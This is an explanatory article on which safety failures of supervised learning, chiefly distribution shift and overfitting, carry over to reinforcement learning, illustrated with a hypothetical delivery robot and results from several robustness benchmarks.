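# Safety problems that reinforcement learning shares with supervised learning

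## Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and the meaning of a shared failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chat assistants. In supervised learning, the more common branch, a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. Nearly every modern reinforcement learning system contains neural networks that an algorithm has tuned to a limited amount of data, much as it would tune an image classifier. Image classifiers have well-known faults. They fail when conditions change, memorize their training set, rely on misleading cues, suffer from gaps and mistakes in the data, and give confident answers about inputs unlike anything in training. How many of these faults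 a robot or chatbot trained by reward will share depends on how the two kinds of learning work and on what "share" means.

### Learning from labelled examples

A supervised learner starts from pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the answer, or label. In an example from Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, x is a set of energy readings from a particle detector and y records whether an electron or a proton caused them. The physicist picks a family of functions f, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, and a loss L(y, f(x)), a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The ideal would be to minimize the risk, which is the expected loss over the probability distribution p(x, y) that generates the data:

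R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]

Nobody knows p, though. The physicist has n samples from it, and minimizes the average loss on those, the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) treat the empirical risk as a proxy for the risk and call the difference, R(f) − R̂(f), the generalization gap. To estimate it, one sets some pairs aside as a test set, uses them in no decision about the model, and compares the loss on them with the training loss. If the test loss is much larger, the model has overfitted, which means it has learned the peculiarities of its sample along with the pattern.

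All this assumes that the training pairs are independent draws from p and that the cases met in use also come from p. Duarte and colleagues show how this assumption fails in their field. Their labelled examples come from an imperfect simulator of the detector, so the real readings follow a somewhat different distribution, a difference called distribution shift. Simulated readings are in-distribution for the classifier, and real ones are, strictly speaking, out-of-distribution. On their account, training on a flawed simulation may merely produce a suboptimal classifier, but testing on data from the same simulation is worse, because it gives the wrong figure for how well the classifier does on real data.

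### Learning from reward

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels from the lobby of an office building to a named desk. Its makers train it in twenty buildings and plan to sell it for use in others. At each moment the world is in some state, which includes where the robot is, which doors are shut and who is standing in the corridor. The robot gets only an observation of that state, through a camera and a few sensors. It then takes an action, such as rolling forward, turning or calling the lift. The world moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward, say 1 when the parcel reaches the right desk and 0 at every other step. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, and one attempted delivery is an episode.

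A policy is good if it earns a high return, the sum of rewards over the episode with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates how discounting reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so the robot learns to hurry even though no one wrote a rule about speed.

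The context is whatever stays fixed during an episode but varies between episodes. Here it is the building, in a video game it may be the level, and for a language model it may be the prompt. Murphy points out that such an agent has to generalize in two ways, across the states of one environment and across environments. In this example, the first means finding the way down a familiar corridor from an unfamiliar angle, and the second means coping with a twenty-first building.

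In reinforcement learning, "the distribution" can therefore mean two things. One is the distribution of contexts. If the training buildings and the customers' buildings are independent draws from one population, the setting is almost the same as in supervised learning, with a building in place of an example and return in place of loss. The generalization gap is then performance in the training buildings minus performance in new ones from the same population. The other is the distribution of single steps. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as p(s, o, a, s′, r), the joint probability of a state, an observation, an action, the next state and the reward. The policy in operation is one of the five mechanisms that generate this distribution, so retraining the robot will change the mix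 of corridors it travels, even if nobody has touched the building. This has no counterpart in the detector example, because the classifier's answers don't affect which particle arrives next.

### The fitted parts of a reinforcement learning system

Early agents kept their policy in a large table with an entry for every state. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) recount in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most interesting problems have far too many states for such a table, so researchers turned to functions that approximate it, and in recent years to neural networks. Up to four parts of a system may be fitted functions of this kind.

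| Part | What it computes | In the delivery robot | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | An action from an observation | Camera image in, "turn left" out | Returns that followed past actions |
| Value function | The expected return from a situation | The worth of standing at the third-floor lift | Rewards collected after such situations |
| Reward model | The reward a person would give | A score for how considerately it passed someone in a corridor | Human ratings or comparisons |
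| World model | The next situation, given an action | Where it will be after rolling forward | Recorded steps |

Few systems have all four. The robot's basic reward, parcel delivered or not, is a hand-written rule that nobody fitted to anything.

The parts differ in how closely they resemble a supervised learner. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) observed that ordinary supervised methods can learn transitions and immediate rewards, but treated the policy as different. Each line of the robot's log records what happened after the robot turned left, which makes it a labelled example for the world model, but no line records which turn would have been right, so the policy has no such labels. The value function falls in between. Its target, the return, is in the log, but it depends on the policy the robot was following, and many algorithms fill in part of the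 target with the network's own current estimate.

For language models, the policy is the model itself, which takes a prompt and produces an answer. Developers usually train it in several stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model, using prompts paired with good answers that the model learns to imitate. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as supervised learning at its core, with the same loss as the model's original training on text.

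Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, whose training method later models followed, OpenAI collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and used 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution. The RLVR stage of the open model Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts. For R1, DeepSeek then made RLVR a large-scale training stage and ran it until the model's benchmark results levelled off.

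Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed record of past interaction, such as last year's delivery logs, without running new trials. The policy may favour actions that rarely appear in the record. Wibowo and colleagues class this as a coverage problem because it can occur even when the environment has not changed.

### The argument for carry-over

The case for expecting supervised learning's failures in all these systems is short:

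1. The policy, value function, reward model and world model are functions fitted to finite data.
2. A fitted function is reliable only near its data.
3. Therefore a system built from such functions inherits their failures.

The data are finite, even when a simulator can easily supply the robot with a billion steps. If those steps all take place in twenty buildings, the policy has been trained in only twenty contexts, and the number of contexts limits how much it can learn about buildings in general.

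The phrase "reliable only near its data" is imprecise, because a learned function can work on inputs it has never met. Whittlestone and colleagues recall that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, faced positions in its match against Lee Sedol that had never come up in training, and still played at least as well as any human expert. According to the theory, with enough data for the family of functions in use, a low average loss in training implies a low average loss on new samples from the same distribution. The theory gives no guarantee for any other distribution, but it doesn't predict failure there either. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that most machine learning systems "only necessarily perform well if the training and test distributions are identical", where "necessarily" leaves open that they may also perform well when the distributions differ.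 They called this reliance on identical distributions an extremely brittle implicit contract, hard to check and rarely met in practice.

An error in one part of a system does not always affect the behaviour of the whole, but the argument's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that it does. Suppose the robot's value function overrates every route by a fifth. The ranking of the routes is unchanged, so a robot that picks the best-rated one drives exactly as before. Many algorithms use a value function only during training and deploy the policy alone, so any errors the value function would make in a new building do no harm there.

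Two further weak points are that the agent gathers its own data and that its actions have later effects. Because the agent gathers its own data, its mistakes affect what it will learn from next. For example, a robot that has come to avoid the east stairwell stops collecting evidence about it. Later effects mean that errors can accumulate, since a robot that takes a wrong turn is then in the wrong corridor, whereas a classifier that mislabels one picture still gets the same next picture. Either feature could make an inherited failure worse, but either could also make it milder, because an agent that practises in the situations its own policy leads to will have data about them.

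The importance of these two points depends on the system. Offline learning removes the first during training, because the data are fixed, but the policy's actions still have later effects once it is running. In standard RLHF, the model generates the answers it trains on, but its answers don't influence the next prompt. According to Lambert, an episode usually consists of one prompt from a dataset and one answer, with a single reward for the whole answer and no discounting. Later effects matter again when the model works through many turns, as a coding agent does. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) use a video app to contrast prediction from passively observed data with an agent that organizes its own data, but concede that this kind of feedback is not unique to reinforcement learning. It can also occur when developers keep retraining a supervised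 model on fresh data that its predictions have helped to shape.

### Early statements of the problem

AI safety researchers discussed the overlap early, though mostly in passing. Amodei and colleagues listed five practical problems, including robustness to distribution shift, which they posed for machine learning in general. A model trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on another, p*, should often perform well on p* and should detect when it is performing badly. For example, a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors. Similarly, a cleaning robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors could damage an office with them. They held that reinforcement learning gives distribution shift "added complexity", but most of the methods they reviewed were for prediction. They also noted that agents can sometimes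 improve their own inputs. An agent that hears badly in a noisy room can move closer to the speaker, which a recognizer working from a recording cannot do.

A year later, in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned such problems into small test environments on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. They called a problem one of specification if the reward the agent sees doesn't match what its designers want, and one of robustness if the two match but the agent still does badly. They classed distribution shift as a robustness problem. In their "lava world", an agent learns to reach a goal past a lake of lava and is then tested with the bridge over the lava shifted by one cell. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent that reached the goal in 12 steps would score 38. After a million training steps,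 two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and some bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

Those dramatic scores come from agents that had trained on a single layout. Leike and colleagues chose this deliberately because they reasoned that training on many lakes would have made the test lake familiar. A supervised learner trained on one image would hardly do better. The experiment therefore shows how little an agent learns from one context, but not how fragile a policy is after training on a thousand. The division into robustness and specification problems also puts the same fault in different categories depending on which part was fitted. Fitting a policy to too few examples counts as a robustness problem, while fitting a reward model to too few examples produces a specification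 problem.

Whittlestone and colleagues, writing for people who work on AI policy, came closest to saying outright that problems carry over from supervised learning to reinforcement learning. They described the difficulty of making agents generalize as "in part" a problem "inherited from the field of ML more broadly". Their example is a robot arm that learns to move one type of object at one place on a factory line. If the model is frozen after training, it will work in that same scenario, but most likely not if the object or position changes. They concluded that most important applications would need agents that keep learning after deployment.

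### A test for carry-over

"In part" doesn't specify how large the part is, so judging a given failure requires a criterion. Under a strict criterion, a failure carries over unchanged if its cause, symptom and measurement are all the same in both kinds of learning. The cause is whatever in the data or the fitting produces the failure, the symptom is what visibly goes wrong, and the measurement is the procedure and quantity used to detect it. The failure is altered if the cause persists but the symptom or measurement differs, and weakened if reinforcement learning removes some of the cause or makes the symptom milder.

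An overfitted reward model meets all three conditions. The cause is too few human comparisons, the symptom is wrong predictions about new comparisons, and the measurement uses a held-out set, as for the particle classifier. The lava world meets only the condition on cause, a difference between the training and test distributions that is also found in supervised learning. The symptom is that the agent spends a hundred steps against a wall or falls into the lava, where a classifier would give a wrong label, and the measurement is average return per episode.

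The measurement matters because figures from one kind of learning do not apply directly to the other. An error rate of 1 percent is good for many classifiers. But a policy that makes a wrong turn 1 percent of the time completes only about 61 percent of its deliveries if each delivery takes fifty turns, any wrong turn loses the parcel, and the errors are independent.

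## Kinds of distribution shift and how their effects are measured

A delivery robot that did well in its training buildings may struggle in a customer's building because the corridors are darker, the floor is slippery, or someone mounted its camera at a different angle. All three are kinds of distribution shift, and a robot that copes with one may fail at another. Supervised learning has standard terms for these differences, and some of them apply exactly to reinforcement learning.

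### Three kinds of shift in supervised learning

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, call the place the training data come from the source domain and the place of use the target domain. With subscripts s and t for the two:

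Covariate shift: pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), but pₛ(y | x) = pₜ(y | x)

Label shift: pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y), but pₛ(x | y) = pₜ(x | y)

Concept shift: pₛ(y | x) ≠ pₜ(y | x)

The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives examples of three kinds of shift in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs faces covariate shift when it is given cartoons, because the pictures look different but what counts as a cat or a dog stays the same. A diagnostic model faces label shift if a disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean. For example, the name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region.

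The type of shift determines what is needed to correct for it. Under covariate shift, unlabelled inputs from the target domain are enough in principle. The engineer weights each training example by pₜ(x)/pₛ(x), which makes the source data count as if they came from the target. This reweighting does not correct concept shift, and an extreme case requires new labels and retraining. Without any assumption about how the two domains relate, robust learning is impossible. The textbook proves this with an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped for every image. The distribution of images stays the same, so no one could detect the change from the images alone.

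### Five parts of a step that can change

A policy has no labels, and its inputs arrive in a sequence that its own actions influence, so three kinds are not enough. Wibowo and colleagues start from the joint distribution of one step of interaction and split it into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

The factors follow the order of events within the step. The last two leave out the observation because it doesn't affect what happens next; for example, a camera image doesn't change how slippery the floor is. The state factor is a separate source of shift only at the start of an episode, as p(s₀), because each later state results from the previous step.

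| Component | Example for the delivery robot | Nearest supervised counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, p(s₀) | More deliveries start at night | Covariate shift, sometimes label shift |
| Observation mechanism, p(o \| s) | A remounted camera | Covariate shift if each image still calls for the same action, otherwise concept shift |
| Policy implementation, p(a \| s, o) | A cheaper chip that rounds the network's numbers | Compressing a classifier after training, which changes the model and not the data |
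| Transition dynamics, p(s′ \| s, a) | A freshly waxed floor | None for a classifier, concept shift for a world model |
| Reward mechanism, p(r \| s, a, s′) | The office starts to penalize noise | Concept shift |

The last column treats the best action for an observation as its label, so the match is only approximate. In the first row, if each camera image completely identifies the robot's situation, a new mix of starting points changes only how often each image appears, which is covariate shift. But if the second and third floors look identical, changing how often the robot starts on each floor changes which floor an image probably shows, and therefore the best action. For a model that guesses the floor from the image, this is label shift, because the floor causes the image as a disease causes symptoms.

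The waxed floor row has no real counterpart for a classifier, which has no dynamics that could change. A world model does predict dynamics, so waxing the floor changes the correct prediction for an input it has seen before.

Wibowo and colleagues count something as a shift only if one of the five generating mechanisms has changed. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, every frame is different, but there is no shift because the rule stays the same. Replacing that rule with random moves would be a shift. Under this definition, retraining the robot so that it takes new corridors is not a shift, but other researchers, who define shift by comparing the data itself, would call it one.

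Their account also separates three facts that people tend to conflate when they use the phrase "distribution shift". The first is which of the five components changed. The second is when it changed. The change may fall between training and deployment, so that a finished policy has to generalize, or during ongoing learning, so that the agent can adapt, or both may happen. The third is what someone observes, such as different trajectories or a lower return. A change in any of the five components could make the return fall from 90 to 60, so an engineer who sees only the fall doesn't know whether to clean the lens or retrain the policy.

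### A shift that the observations hide

Sometimes the observations show no sign of the shift. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts either on the left or on the right. At first, 70 percent of episodes begin on the left, and the camera image is accurate. After the shift, only 30 percent begin there, but the camera flips its image, so an agent on the right sees what appears to be the left side, and 70 percent of episodes still appear to begin on the left.

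| True side, camera image | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Left, "left" | 0.7 | 0 |
| Right, "right" | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right, "left" | 0 | 0.7 |
| Left, "right" | 0 | 0.3 |

The camera shows "left" 70 percent of the time in both periods. A monitor that compares today's images with the training images therefore detects no difference, even though every image is now wrong. If the agent earns its reward by stepping towards the middle, a policy that did this perfectly before the shift will now step into the wall every time.

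The example with flipped cat and dog labels has the same structure, since the distribution of inputs stays the same while the correct response to each input reverses. Unlike a classifier, however, the agent can detect the change by acting. If it steps right and sees itself move left, it can detect the mirroring, provided that something in the system compares the expected movement with the observed one. A policy that simply maps images to actions makes no such comparison, so it will keep walking into the wall.

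### Where the two settings coincide

For one kind of change, the arithmetic of supervised learning carries over to reinforcement learning without any adjustment. Suppose that the context c is drawn at the start of each episode and that the policy cannot affect the draw. Write J(π | c) for the expected return of policy π in context c, and R(f | c) for the risk of a classifier f on inputs of type c. Then

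J(π) = Σ p(c) J(π | c)

R(f) = Σ p(c) R(f | c)

Both are averages over contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. If only the mix of contexts changes, the weights change but the value for each context stays the same.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot completes 95 percent of its deliveries by day and 60 percent by night. With a reward of 1 per completed delivery and no discounting, its expected return is its success rate. When 90 percent of the work is by day, that rate is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 percent. If the customer switches to an even split between day and night, the rate falls to 77.5 percent. An image classifier that is right on 95 percent of daytime pictures and 60 percent of night-time ones has the same drop in accuracy when the mix of pictures changes in the same way.

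The scores of 95 and 60 already include any lasting consequences of the robot's mistakes within an episode, so changing the mix of day and night can only change the average. Moving 40 points of weight from day to night lowers the average by 0.4 × 35 = 14 points, and no mix can bring it below 60. The cause, symptom and measurement are the same as for the classifier, so this failure carries over to reinforcement learning unchanged.

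The reweighting used in supervised learning also works here. Suppose the engineer has 100 test episodes from the old mix, 90 by day and 10 by night, and wants to predict performance under the new mix, which is half day and half night. Each daytime episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each night-time episode a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If 95 percent of the daytime episodes and 6 of the 10 night-time episodes succeeded, the estimate is the correct 77.5 percent, but it depends heavily on ten episodes and has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The method fails if there are no night-time episodes. Dive into Deep Learning points out that an input that occurs in the target but never in the source would need an infinite weight.

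Floor friction is also a context, like time of day, if it stays fixed for the whole episode. If a robot trained on some slippery floors and now encounters them more often, the formula applies as it did for day and night. But if the robot never encountered a slippery floor, the sum has no term for that context, and the missing term cannot be estimated from the robot's old test results.

The equivalence also fails if the policy influences the draw. Suppose orders split evenly between day and night, and the office sends the robot out again, under the same conditions, after each failed delivery. A daytime parcel then takes 1/0.95 = 1.05 attempts on average and a night-time parcel 1/0.6 = 1.67. Night-time attempts make up 61 percent of the total, and the success rate per attempt drops from 77.5 to 73.5 percent, without any change in the orders. The textbook gives a supervised example in which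 a lender's model associates Oxford shoes with repayment, and all applicants start wearing them once the lender acts on this.

Reweighting gets much harder when the change is inside the episode. Wibowo and colleagues, drawing on work on offline reinforcement learning, explain that a trajectory's weight is the product of one ratio per step. If each of 50 steps is 1.1 times as likely under the new conditions, the whole trajectory is about 117 times as likely, and a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

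### Robustness to one change but not another

The context formula covers one policy and one kind of change. Several groups have built test suites that apply one kind of change at a time to find out whether an agent that handles one will also handle others.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, assembled more than 60 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics, and added modules that disturb the observation, the reward, the action or the environment. The disturbance can be random noise, a change to the robot's body, outside interference, or an adversary's choice. In one experiment they used PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps, to train a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. The runner averaged a return of 5,751 without noise, according to results tabulated by Wibowo and colleagues. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1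 to its observations after training reduced the return to 901, a loss of 84 percent. Adding the same amount of noise to its actions reduced the return to 3,790, a loss of 34 percent.

The comparison is imperfect because 0.1 units of noise in a joint sensor and 0.1 units in a motor command may not be equally severe. Runners that trained with noise in the rewards and then ran without it scored 6,812, 18 percent better than the baseline. However, this result compares two differently trained policies, so it does not measure how a shift affects a single policy.

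Gu and colleagues also found that performance fell fastest when the noise appeared only after training. One algorithm designed to respect safety limits even did better with disturbances present in training than without them. In another test, they had a language model read the state and the reward and choose false sensor readings for a four-legged robot. These did more damage than random readings from the same range, so robustness to noise of a given size is little evidence of robustness to deliberately chosen errors.

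In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained eight algorithms to act from camera images, using one fixed scene per task. They then tested the finished policies, with no further learning, under new colours, lighting, camera positions, scene layouts and robot bodies. No algorithm did well under every change, and some that coped with one change did badly under another. On three tasks with a simulated hand, PIE-G, which builds on a network pretrained on photographs, succeeded about 86 percent of the time in training, 60 percent under a hard change of colours and 16 percent under a hard change of camera. SGQN, which learns to pick out the pixels that matter for its decision, fell from about 89 percent in training to 32 percent and 51 percent under the same changes. VRL3 fell from about 90 percent to zero under even an easy change of colours, but still succeeded 61 percent of the time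 under an easy change of camera.

These training figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published learning curves. The drops are steep partly because each agent had seen only one scene, just as the lava-world agents had trained on only one layout.

Both suites test policies that have finished training. Wibowo and colleagues instead tested agents that can keep learning, on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and a goal. They compared three algorithms. PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly from fresh experience, while DQN learns a value for each action from a store of past steps. After 250 episodes, they changed one component and let the agents continue for another 150. The agent started from a different side, the obstacles began to move, the rewards changed size, the agent's view shifted by one cell, or the program rounded the numbers used to choose actions. The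 table gives each algorithm's average shift adaptation score over five runs. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the agent performs well and recovers quickly after the change.

| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation mechanism | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
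| Reward mechanism | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN handled moving obstacles better than any other change, while PPO handled them worse than any other. Scores varied widely between runs, so many of the smaller gaps mean little, but this one also appears in the plain success rates. When the obstacles began to move, DQN's average success rate fell from 96 to 80 percent and PPO's fell from 73 to 46 percent.

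Several of these experiments show that robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to others, but the different kinds may still be related. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in RL-ViGen, the four methods designed for visual generalization lost 30 to 40 percent of their return under new backgrounds, while the three others lost 87 to 90 percent. The same four also did slightly better than the others when the experimenters swapped the robot arm for another model, although every method then lost at least three quarters of its return. All the agents were small networks in simulators, so these results are not evidence about large pretrained models.

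### What the measures capture and miss

The simplest measure is the drop in return between the old conditions and the new, often as a percentage of the old return. This percentage can make a poor agent look robust. In RL-ViGen's driving simulator, an algorithm called DrQ lost 40 percent of its return in the hardest weather, while SRM lost 51 percent. But DrQ's return fell from 38 to 23 and SRM's from 92 to 45, so SRM still had about twice the return. Yuan and colleagues suspect that DrQ had learned to respond in much the same way to every image, so a change in the view would affect it less.

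Percentage losses in return also depend on where the return's zero point is set, which is arbitrary, whereas zero accuracy means the same thing in every task. For example, adding 5,000 points to every HalfCheetah episode, regardless of the agent's behavior, would not change which policy is best, but it would shrink the loss under observation noise from 84 to 45 percent. Success rates avoid this problem, as does rescaling the return between a fixed worst and best value, as long as everyone uses the same two values.

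Averages also hide contexts where performance is poor. Suppose the robot succeeds 95 percent of the time in eighteen buildings, 60 percent in another and 20 percent in the last. The average is 89.5 percent, the worst case is 20 percent, and the average of the worst tenth, a tail measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 40 percent. Gu and colleagues list both worst-case performance and CVaR among the measures of robustness for agents, and Liu and colleagues describe methods for training supervised models to minimize the corresponding losses. These statistics are the same in reinforcement learning and supervised learning, and they are noisy in both. If all twenty buildings had the same true success rate of 90 percent and the engineer ran ten deliveries in each, there would be a 77 percent chance of seeing seven or fewer successes in at least one building. The worst case would then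 look alarming even though no building was worse than any other. A tail average is less noisy because it pools several contexts, but someone has to choose how large the tail should be.

Random seeds are the starting numbers from which a program generates its chance events, including a network's initial weights and an agent's early exploration. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different policies, so researchers train several times and report an interval. RL-ViGen uses five seeds per task and reports 95 percent intervals. With five runs, such an interval typically extends 1.24 standard deviations to either side of the mean, and with ten runs 0.72, so small differences between algorithms are often undetectable. Testing one trained policy a hundred times measures only the chance variation in the test, and doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced an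 equally robust policy. Adding seeds also doesn't account for the possibility that the real shift will differ from the one in the test.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the agent would have changed anyway. In the grid experiment, PPO's average success rose from 73.3 to 75.6 percent after its view slid by a cell, as if the shift had helped. In fact PPO was still learning, and the runs without any shift improved more. The remedy is a control run. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, recommend a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

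DiD = (after − before) with the shift − (after − before) without it

DQN's success rate over all 400 episodes averaged 0.687 without a shift and 0.479 when its view slid. The first 250 episodes were the same in both cases, so the whole gap of 0.208 comes from the last 150, which gives a corrected fall of 0.208 × 400/150 = 0.55. The uncorrected before-and-after fall was 0.52. The two are close because DQN had already learned most of what it would learn before the shift.

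Fujimoto and colleagues apply the method to finished policies in simulators. If the simulator is deterministic and both runs use the same seeds, the two runs are identical up to the moment of the shift. The "before" terms then cancel, and the effect is the difference between the runs afterwards. In one experiment, five agents jointly managed the energy use of several buildings. Replacing one or two of them with agents trained in another group made little difference, but replacing three made performance collapse. Replacing just one with an untrained agent was even worse. For each agent that stayed, a new partner is a change in transition dynamics, because the same action now has different results.

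Their method needs an experimenter who controls when the shift occurs. With ordinary classifiers this takes almost no extra work, because one can run the same test pictures with and without the disturbance. But a robot already at work cannot be compared with an identical robot in an unshifted copy of the building. They also concede that the method does not cover environments with chance events. For such cases they suggest forecasting performance from its past record, with an interval around the forecast. They warn that an average over the whole test hides how performance changes over time. They imagine three agents with the same average return of 10, of which one stays level, one declines slowly, and the third starts highest and ends lowest.

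The shift adaptation score (SAS) in the table above is an attempt to compress level and recovery into one number. All performance figures in it run from 0 to 1:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H_post)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end)]

Z_end is performance at the end of the observation period. Z_final is average performance after the shift, moved part of the way towards the average before the shift. T_rec is the time the agent took to climb back to a target level, H_post is the length of the period, and Δ_rec is the rise in performance from its lowest point to the end of the period. The numerator measures how well the agent did, and the denominator penalizes slow recovery, most heavily if the agent is still doing badly when the period ends.

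For DQN with moving obstacles, the averages were Z_final = 0.844, Z_end = 0.912, T_rec = 91 of 150 episodes and Δ_rec = 0.252. These give a numerator of 0.877 and a denominator of 1.04, so the score is 0.84, close to the 0.837 that Wibowo and colleagues got by scoring each run and averaging. Rounding the network's numbers harmed DQN less on average, leaving 87 percent success after the change, compared with 80 percent with moving obstacles. DQN still scored lower with rounding, at 0.756, because its performance was falling when the period ended and the final point counts heavily.

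If two agents have the same average performance after the shift and everything else is equal, the adjustment inside Z_final gives the better score to the agent that lost more. For example, if both average 0.5 after the shift, an agent that held steady at 0.5 gets a Z_final of 0.5, while one that fell from 0.9 gets 0.63. Wibowo and colleagues also chose the recovery target, setting it at 0.9, well above the 0.73 that PPO had reached before the shift.

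They report the immediate impact of the shift separately, as the change in success rate from the last episode before it to the first one after. In the grid experiment, these figures all lie between −0.020 and +0.004. The success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, which one episode can change by at most 0.02, so these figures cannot show how much harm a shift did at first.

### The choice of shifts to test

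Each of these measures depends on which tests were chosen. Wibowo and colleagues reviewed eleven published experimental set-ups, and none changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. Their selection was illustrative, and they class a repainted background as a change to the initial state, so the gap is partly a matter of definition. Still, it shows that a broad claim can rest on a narrow test. In *CROP*, Altmann, Ritz and colleagues (2023) present a method for "distributional-shift robust" reinforcement learning that reduces the agent's observation to what is nearby or otherwise relevant. They tested it on grids and mazes with new layouts. The results are evidence about new layouts, but they don't show how the same agents would perform if their view shifted by one cell, the change that cut DQN's success rate from 96 percent to 44 percent.

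Even when the list of tests is varied, the summary score depends on the mix, because an average over tests is a context average whose weights the experimenter chose. On the simulated hand again, SGQN leads PIE-G by 41.5 to 38 when the average covers one hard colour test and one hard camera test. With three colour tests for every camera test, and the same scores on each kind, PIE-G leads by 49 to 37. Reporting the worst score instead removes the weights and puts SGQN ahead by 32 to 16, but adding a test on which SGQN scores lower could reverse that.

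## Overfitting to the training environments

A policy can fail in new buildings even if they are the same kind as the ones it trained in. Suppose the delivery robot's makers pick forty office buildings at random from one list, train in twenty and test in the other twenty. If the robot does much worse in the second twenty, it has overfitted to the first. Distribution shift can't explain the drop, because both sets came from the same list. Training selected the policy for its returns in the first twenty buildings, and some of those returns depended on coincidences, such as a red door beside the busiest desk.

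Written with N training contexts cᵢ and M fresh contexts c′ⱼ from the same distribution, the generalization gap is

gap = (1/N) Σ J(π | cᵢ) − (1/M) Σ J(π | c′ⱼ)

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) applies a formula of this kind to simulated control tasks, where the context is the random seed that fixes how an episode starts. In one task, Thrower, an arm has to throw a ball into a box. The average return on 100 test seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two, −53 after five and still −50 after 100. When there were five boxes and a signal for which to aim at, the agent overfitted even after training on 100 seeds. The number of contexts an agent needs therefore depends on how much the contexts vary.

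Overfitting and distribution shift can occur in the same experiment. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a small version of the game Zelda, using a program that built a new level for every episode. On new levels from that program, the agents averaged 4.38 points out of a possible 6.87, while random play earned 0.22. On five levels designed by people, they averaged between −0.29 and 2.49 out of a possible 8 or 10. Overfitting to particular levels cannot explain the low scores on the human-designed levels, because training was designed not to repeat levels, but those five levels also came from a different source than the training levels.

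### Why a score on the training game hides the problem

Supervised learning has long required a separate test set, but Justesen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning researchers commonly reported results on the same task the agent had trained on. The main benchmark was a collection of Atari games, and an agent that trained on Pong was scored on Pong. Researchers can't tell from a high score alone whether such an agent learned to play the game or learned which buttons to press in a sequence of situations that hardly varies.

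In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels learn to play a game's levels in general. Their benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates from a seed. To imitate Atari, they started every training episode on the same level and moved the agent through the same sequence of levels until it failed. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level, but in most games they became competent on the first several, and their training scores rose. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the scores fell sharply, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general.

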